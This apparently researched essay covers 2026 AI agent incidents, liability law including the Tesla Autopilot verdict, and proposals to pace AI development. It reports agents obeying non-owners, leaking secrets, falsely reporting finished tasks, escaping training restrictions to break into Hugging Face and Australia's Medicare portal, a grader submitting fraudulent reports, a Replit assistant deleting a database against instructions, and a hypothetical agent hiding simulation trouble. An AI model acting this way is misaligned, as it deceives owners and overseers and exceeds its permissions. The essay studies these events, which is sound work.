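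The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to each other. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. An owner who relied on the agent's report would have had no reason to look further.

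Shapira and colleagues argue that users have not yet formed protective habits for dealing with agents, which is plausible because few people have had time to. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. But the experiment did not test the claim directly, because its participants were AI researchers looking for weaknesses. One successful trick shows that a weakness exists, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

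Some of the tricks also failed. For example, an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. The agents rarely took the initiative, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions even after being told to act alone. A person was still involved in most of what they did, partly because the software that scheduled their tasks was unreliable. An owner who gets used to an agent asking for help might be poorly prepared for a later version that doesn't.

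### Is detection getting faster?

The 2026 incidents may also give some reason for hope. Nine days, or even four months, is short compared with the three years between the release of Epic's sepsis tool and the study that exposed its weakness. No one appears to have suffered physical harm, although the attack occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks, according to California's complaint. OpenAI's search of its old records also shows that AI has an advantage over aviation in recorded data, though someone has to decide to examine it.

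OpenAI also changed its procedures. In September it published the first six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Under the framework, it promised to publish cases within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, or twelve if they needed a minor investigation. The company extended its monitoring to all its tests and reinforcement learning, the part of training in which models learn from rewards. It paused some training in September, though California alleges that the pause lasted only five days. In November it agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its models and records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

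The delays seem to have shortened too. OpenAI announced its September pause five days after an agent escaped its restrictions during training. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to submit fraudulent reports, and the case was on the public list within ten days.

But the delays for recent cases would look short even if nothing had improved. Suppose agents cause two incidents every week, and the developer finds one after five days and the other after a hundred. In mid-October, the list will include every incident from the spring, half of them with long delays. It will include only the September incidents that the developer found quickly, because the developer will not find the others until December or later. The new monitoring is a better reason for optimism than the short delays on the list. If it works, few additional incidents from autumn 2026 should emerge during 2027.

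OpenAI adds that its agents were running without the safeguards in its products. In a test after the breach, the instructions and software around ChatGPT's models reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems, at best by a factor of 100 or more. This is the company's own figure, from one kind of test, but it suggests that customers face a lower risk than the summer's incidents imply.

Agents have also done damage in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A payment from the wrong account is easier to overlook than a missing database, and OpenAI took about three months to find one in its own detailed records. A small business that gives an agent access to its accounts may have no record of what the agent did except the agent's own reports.

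## Liability: the Tesla Autopilot verdict and the rules for AI agents

A business whose AI agent pays the wrong person could try to recover the loss from the company that sold the agent, the developer of the model inside it or its own insurer, or it could end up bearing the loss itself. Liability law determines who bears the loss, usually long after the mistake.

Liability is meant to compensate people for harm. It also deters carelessness, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In a lawsuit, a court can order the company to hand over test results, emails and logs that an injured person could not otherwise see.

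### Negligence, defects and foreseeability

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The harm must also have been foreseeable, meaning that a sensible person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk of something like it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

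*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of the accident it would prevent and *L* the loss. If a $5 part would remove a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 million accident, a manufacturer should fit it, because the expected loss is $10.

When a failure mode is unfamiliar, a developer has no estimate of *P*, the probability of harm. Before the first accident, it can argue, often honestly, that it had no reason to expect one. After that accident, the whole industry has been warned, and the argument is much harder to make. The first people harmed by a new kind of failure therefore tend to have the weakest negligence claims.

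Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that its agents would break into Hugging Face in particular, but it could much more easily have foreseen that an agent told to look for security weaknesses might find one outside its test.

Product liability puts more of the burden on manufacturers. Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm caused by a defective product however careful it was, but the definition of a defect still depends on what was foreseeable. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests. A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Under either test, the court has to judge the product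 by what engineers knew when the company made it.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but McGee was supposed to supervise it throughout. He pressed the accelerator, which raised the car's speed from 45 mph, Autopilot's limit for that road, to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

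The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the undisputed facts, some of which were bad for Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road.

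Tesla also had a record of how McGee drove. In the three months he had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", interruptions of Autopilot triggered by his inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and restarting Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning short of another. Tesla's monitoring detected the misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict what he could do.

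Other facts helped Tesla. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had shown an alert that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that he might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

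McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that watching the road was his job, but he also thought it would stop for a parked car. His testimony suggests that a person can be right about a system in general and still be wrong about how it will act in a critical situation. Similarly, participants in the trivia experiment judged an AI's average performance more accurately than its performance on its weak topics.

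### A third of the blame and $243 million

Tesla usually settles crash lawsuits or gets them dismissed, so jury trials are rare, according to Fortune (2025). The judge, Beth Bloom, threw out claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let the jury decide whether Tesla's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. The victims had never chosen to rely on Autopilot, and the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) notes that this was the first such case with a third-party victim.

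The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had software that prevented Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla answered that McGee alone had caused the crash. On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled a separate claim.

The jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and another $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). If the compensatory sums are Tesla's 33% share of the losses, the total was about $129 million.

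Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce Tesla's bill to about $170 million. The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was again blaming McGee's recklessness.

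The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls such awards an "innovation tax". It argues that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety technology without three others, none of which was standard in 2019, and that other manufacturers will respond by leaving out new features. It also points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to develop safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

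The Chamber's argument is reasonable for braking but weaker for the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. Tesla could have limited Autopilot to suitable roads without removing it. It is less certain that this would have prevented the crash, given what the plaintiffs' experts conceded.

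Economists such as Polinsky and Shavell justify punitive damages by deterrence rather than outrage. If a company pays for only one in every *n* accidents it causes, it will take too little care unless it pays *n* times the harm for that one. Tesla's total bill was 5.7 times its compensatory damages, which would be about right if it escaped payment in five out of six cases. Jurors don't calculate awards this way, and nobody knows how often Tesla actually escapes payment.

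### Six years, and a different product

| Stage | Tesla Autopilot |
|---|---|
| Authority given | Steering and speed under a driver's supervision, from 2015 |
| Failure first appeared | By 2016, in another fatal crash. This crash was on 25 April 2019 |
| Failure noticed | US accident investigators recommended limits on where such systems work in 2017 |
| Remedy | Camera monitoring from 2021, recall in December 2023 |
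| Responsibility | Jury verdict in August 2025, appeal open in November 2026 |
| System replaced by then? | Yes, after years of software and hardware changes |

The verdict came six years and three months after the crash. The Benavides family took almost two of those years to sue, and the courts took more than four. Meanwhile, Tesla began using cameras inside newer cars to monitor drivers, recalled about two million vehicles to strengthen Autopilot's warnings, and started a small robotaxi service in Austin weeks before the trial. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the leading AI model would change about 47 times over the same length of time.

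The jury's finding is less out of date than it may seem, because it was not about a particular version of the software. A company may be liable if it tells customers not to use a product somewhere, knows they do so anyway, and doesn't stop them when it could. A developer of AI agents can apply that lesson to the permissions it lets customers grant. Still, the companies had the investigators' recommendation eight years before the verdict, so the trial gave them more a financial incentive than new information.

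Lawsuits can also uncover facts that a company's own monitoring has missed or lost. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. But lawsuits often settle before such facts become public.

### Can a machine leave nobody responsible?

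The Tesla jury could divide the blame because a driver was present and engineers had written the rules for when Autopilot would work. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias considered machines that keep learning while they are in use. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could control and knew enough to predict. If a machine develops rules that nobody wrote or can inspect, neither its manufacturer nor its operator meets those conditions. Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unjust, so society must give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

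In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people make the opposite mistake when they blame the nearest human operator for failures that person had little control over. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and its maker by taking the blame. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, after which the public focused more on the pilots than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

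In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The software had detected her several seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, as McGee was, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that almost always works, which people do badly.

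In a white paper summarised on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, the law professor Daniel Gervais and the Stanford fellow John Nay reply to the idea of a gap. They separate the question of whether an AI system is a legal person from that of to whom its conduct is attributed. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and hold employers liable for what their employees do at work. Courts could likewise attribute an AI agent's conduct to its developer, the business that deployed it or its user, without treating the agent as a person.

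Gervais and Nay suggest five things for a court to consider before it treats an agent's conduct as intentional:

- how far the agent went beyond its instructions
- how persistently it pursued its goal
- whether its designers meant people to trust it
- whether anyone can explain what it did
- where it was deployed, and around whom

The agent that kept trying Australia's Medicare portal after repeated refusals would rate highly for persistence. No court has adopted the list as a test, but two early cases are consistent with the general approach. A Florida court let several claims proceed over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot, without deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for what it told a customer.

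Gervais and Nay are persuasive about law, but they don't refute Matthias, who was writing about moral blame. A legislature can make a company pay for harm it could not have predicted, as a cost of doing business, without morally blaming it. It is harder to decide how much each party should pay when one company trained the model, another connected it to a payment system, and a customer gave it vague instructions.

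### New rules for software and agents

| Rule | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Victims can claim for defective software without proving fault |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposed in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made fault easier to prove |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, high-risk duties due in December 2027 | Safety duties, but no general right to compensation |
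| California's AB 316 | Signed in October 2025 | Defendants cannot use an AI's autonomy as a defence |
| US AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Agents would have to serve their users' interests |
| UK regulators' joint statement | Published by early November 2026 | Businesses remain responsible for their agents |

The Product Liability Directive makes the largest change. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer that still controls a system after sale can be liable for defects introduced by updates or by the system's learning. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely.

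The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. A company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, unless a member state has removed that defence. A developer could try to use the defence for an unfamiliar kind of failure.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of the remaining claims. If a victim showed that a company had broken certain duties, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national negligence rules, which differ between countries, still apply.

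The EU AI Act concentrates on preventing harm, and its drafters did not have today's agents in mind. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) points out that the act requires a way to stop a high-risk system but assumes that stopping is simple. An agent that has already sent a payment may have no safe state to return to. Only model developers must address misuse specifically, while companies that build agents on those models face only general cybersecurity requirements. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards and official guidance to fill the gaps, which would be quicker than amending the act.

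AB 316 bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. When an agent fails in an unfamiliar way, a company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure, which was always a more serious defense in such cases than the one the law removes.

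Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act is mainly about competition between shopping agents. Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that agents would owe their users fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that a trustee owes. Amazon's assistant, for instance, would have to act for the shopper, not Amazon. In November the European Commission proposed that shoppers individually approve any purchase that the agent's provider earns money for suggesting.

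In Britain, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications chose to apply existing law to AI agents. They wrote in a joint statement that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it" (quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce*, 2026). The competition regulator, the CMA, treats an agent's conduct like an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent, and can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover (Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law*).

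In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the regulators also said they expect companies to check each product change against the rules after launch. They had a test case within days, when Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain. Meta amended its consumer terms after talks with the CMA and agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting with the data protection regulator, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). This is much faster than a lawsuit, but it depends partly on Meta's cooperation.

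A study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, found that the law in England and Wales gave "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). Its disagreement with those who think existing British law is enough is smaller than it looks. Consumer law deals fairly well with an agent that wrongly refuses a refund, but the institute was also concerned with assistants that affect people's emotional wellbeing or opinions, and in those cases it is much less clear what legal right anyone has lost.

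### Contracts and insurance

A business that is liable to its customers for an AI agent's mistakes may recover little from its supplier, because software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability. Under OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024, for example, the limit was $100 or the customer's last year of fees, whichever was greater. If a retailer paid £20,000 a year for an agent that wrongly refused £2 million in refunds, and its contract limited liability to one year's fees, it could recover at most 1% of the cost.

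Large customers can negotiate their contracts, and Legal 500 advises them to settle in advance who pays when an agent exceeds its permissions or when a supplier adds an ability without approval. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* reports that many large companies forbid their suppliers to use AI agents at all, and calls these bans too broad because they cover even harmless scheduling tools. A small business usually has to accept the standard terms.

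Insurance could cover the difference, but some insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI-related claims. An organisation that drafts standard American policy wording also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Other insurers, however, have begun to sell cover designed for AI.

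Insurers can absorb one very large claim more easily than thousands of simultaneous ones. They can insure houses against fire because fires mostly break out separately, so a year's premiums can cover that year's losses. If ten thousand companies use the same model and an update makes it delete records, they may all claim in the same week. Insurers also use past losses to set prices, and those are a poor guide when the product keeps changing.

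### Losses too large for a company to pay

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. A developer worth $1 billion might have a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on a precaution, even one that could prevent up to $100 million a year in expected harm.

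The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must carry private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any damage beyond it.

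In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed a similar scheme for developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers, model the risks and press for better rules. A shared insurance pool would also give each developer an interest in its rivals' safety.

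The comparison has weaknesses. The nuclear pool includes more than ninety reactors, while only a few companies develop the most advanced AI. Five of them would each have to contribute over $3 billion to match the nuclear total. The largest could probably afford that, but a start-up could not. A cap on liability also subsidizes the industry if the worst accident would cost far more than the cap.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested another way to charge for catastrophes, by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophic. If an accident shows that a developer took a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the additional award would be $100 million. The developer would pay while it still existed and had money. But a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and experts could easily disagree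 by a factor of a thousand.

### Harm that nobody can prove, or nobody notices

Large sums were not the obstacle in hospitals, where a patient harmed by poor software would struggle to prove it. In most negligence cases, a claimant has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose faulty software raises the death rate for a condition from 10% to 15%. Among 1,000 patients, 150 die, 50 of them because of the software. The chance that it caused any particular death is

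(15 − 10) / 15 = 33%,

so without further evidence every family loses, although the software killed 50 people. The risk would have to more than double before statistics alone could prove a case. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, which helps, and the EU's new presumption may help where complexity is the obstacle.

Good logs make other kinds of cases easier. If an agent deletes a database, its logs may show the exact command, so a court could see what happened without statistics. The Tesla jury had data on what the car had detected before the crash. Legislators could make such evidence available in more cases by requiring companies to keep these records and letting courts presume that any missing records would have hurt the company's case.

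Some harms never reach a court because the people affected don't know they have a claim. A family whose relative died of sepsis after a late alert had no reason to suspect the software. Other harms are too small to sue over. If an agent overcharges a million customers by £2 each, the total is £2 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover £2. Class actions can combine such claims where the law allows them, and a regulator like the CMA can act without waiting for one. But someone has to compare prices to detect the overcharge, and customers who let an agent shop for them have probably stopped doing so.

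## Proposals to slow or stage the handover of authority

Courts mostly act after harm has occurred. Other proposals would give institutions more time beforehand, make a system's authority depend on evidence, or help institutions learn faster.

### Slowing the systems down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together.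 The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what can go wrong. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught them little, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent.

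Pacing addresses premise 5, that experience builds up more slowly than organisations hand over authority. It would also reduce model turnover, giving institutions longer to study each model before it was replaced. However, it would not limit what a bank or a hospital lets an existing model do.

Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the most advanced developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and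 security. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long a wait would need to be. Fourteen days would have been long enough to trace the Hugging Face attack, but not to discover the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal or the source of the RubyGems attack. Ninety days would also have been long enough to discover the Medicare intrusion, but only if OpenAI had spent that time searching its records.

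A delay can also make the next release harder to understand. In the toy model of turnover, institutions knew a smaller share of the failure modes on release day if developers saved up changes and shipped them together. The same would happen if a company postponed a release but kept changing the model. Elon Musk expected something like this. He replied to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would not have prevented OpenAI's incidents, because those agents were still in training or testing.

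### Competitors who do not wait

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it changed its policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

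Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model anyway. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Anthropic itself had kept announcing more powerful models after Amodei's first essay.

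OpenAI has also paused. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to stop training its models for a time, and that society might need time "to harden" against new abilities. The company announced a two-week pause in one kind of training in August and paused again in September. These pauses show that companies will stop after a scare, but they lasted days or weeks, and Amodei wants a year or two.

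Alaga and Schuett proposed a way around the dilemma in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause and notify the others, who would pause similar work until safeguards were in place. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous abilities. But an agreement between competitors to hold back products may break competition law, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support.

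The US government has so far refused to slow AI in general. In September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press, and the accord he signed with six companies that month is voluntary. But his administration has restricted particular models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how the administration barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. The government later lifted the restriction.

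To speed up its adoption of AI, the Pentagon issued a directive in January 2026 requiring the armed forces to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Enow's *The 30-Day problem*. OpenAI took longer than that to discover what its agent had done in Australia, so soldiers could be using a model before its developer knows of a serious fault. The directive leaves existing law in place and does not by itself give a model autonomy, but it is strong evidence against the claim that institutions doing dangerous work always adopt AI slowly.

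A developer that tries to limit the authority of its own models may be penalized for it. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance within the US or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

Even people who want a slower pace disagree about who should set it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that the largest companies would write the rules to keep others out and that nobody would restrain the officials in charge. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough and has proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control, according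 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. The answer would show how much of the disagreement is about China and how much is about whether Anthropic can build such systems safely.

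### Making authority depend on evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. An operator that can't show its platform is safe may not run it. Requiring safety cases for AI would also address premise 5, because a system would get no more authority until someone had produced the evidence, however long that took.

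METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. A regulator that required an adequate safety case would have to withhold approval here, even though both the developer and the reviewer thought the models were probably safe.

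Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case missed the danger because they had largely assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. An outsider with good access is more likely to challenge an assumption like that.

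In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's permission to publish.

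The small number of evaluators is an obvious weakness. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The companies also choose their own evaluators.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop a training run. Bank supervision shows why access is not enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

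### An agent that pays invoices

DeBardeleben argues that the trust an organisation places in an AI system should depend on what the system can change and how hard the change is to undo. A hypothetical firm that pays 10,000 invoices a year could apply this to an AI agent by spending £2 of a clerk's time checking each payment.

| Level of authority | What the agent may do | Evidence required first |
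|---|---|---|
| Advice | Prepare payments for a clerk to approve | Correct results on last year's invoices |
| Reversible action | Schedule payments, which the bank holds for two days | 600 payments without an error, and staff catch all 60 errors planted to test them |
| Small irreversible action | Send up to £1,000 immediately, with a daily limit of £20,000 | 3,000 payments without an error |
| Large irreversible action | Send up to £100,000 immediately | 150,000 payments without an error |

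The numbers come from the rule of three. After 600 payments without an error, the highest plausible error rate is 3/600, or one in 200. That rate is tolerable while staff can cancel a payment, provided they notice mistakes. If they catch all 60 planted errors, they probably miss no more than 5%, so a wrong payment should get through at most about once in 4,000 payments.

After 3,000 payments without an error, the highest plausible error rate is one in 1,000. The expected loss on a £1,000 payment is then at most £1, which is less than the cost of checking it. For a £100,000 payment, checking is worth its cost unless the error rate is below one in 50,000. Showing that the rate is that low would take 150,000 payments without an error, or 15 years of the firm's invoices, so a person should keep approving the large payments.

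The rule is reliable only if future invoices resemble past ones. A fraudster who discovers that a sentence hidden in an invoice changes the agent's behaviour will keep using it, so the firm should have someone try such tricks before each promotion. The daily limit, like a trading halt, caps the loss from a fault nobody foresaw.

A change can also be easy to reverse but hard to notice. DeBardeleben imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen a tolerance so that the run finishes and the sign of trouble disappears. A scientist could undo the change in seconds, but might not notice it before publishing the result.

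### Approving updates in advance

Frequent model changes would undermine this scheme. The firm needs about 16 weeks to collect 3,000 payments, but the leading model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks. A firm that always switched to the newest model and restarted its count would never get beyond reversible actions. It could instead run each new model on its saved invoices in an afternoon and compare the answers. This would show which invoices the old model handled correctly and the new one does not, but it would miss faults that appear only on new kinds of invoices.

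The FDA uses a similar idea for medical devices. Since a December 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing the software changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan for a sepsis tool, for example, might allow retraining on each hospital's patients if the new version still ranked patients correctly at least 80% of the time using only data recorded before any sign of treatment.

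Advance approval works for changes that a manufacturer can describe. It suits a sepsis tool much better than a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know what the next version can do until after training.

### Helping institutions learn faster

Premise 4 holds that protections grow mainly out of experience. Incident reporting would share that experience more widely, and early testing would provide it before anyone is hurt. California's law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal intrusion four weeks after recording it, so a similar deadline would have roughly halved that delay, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the intrusion. The law also mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a quiet intrusion like this one might not have to be reported.

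Government institutes can test models before release. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published the results of their first joint test, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 36% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and testers got it to give answers its safeguards should have prevented, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The institutes also need other agencies to tell them what happens after release. Australia's institute heard about the Medicare portal only after the site had gone offline.

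Identifying who is responsible could also be faster. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that would link every agent to a legally responsible person or company, and software that would check each action against the relevant law. A register might have spared RubyGems four months of uncertainty if OpenAI's agents had been on it. But the software could block only what somebody had thought to prohibit, and nobody has tested the scheme at scale.

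Bernardi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restricting an AI ability gets harder as more developers become able to build it. They therefore recommend also reducing the harm the ability does once it has spread, by preventing harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. For instance, a hospital could prepare for AI-assisted hacking by fixing weak software and keeping backups that an attacker cannot reach.

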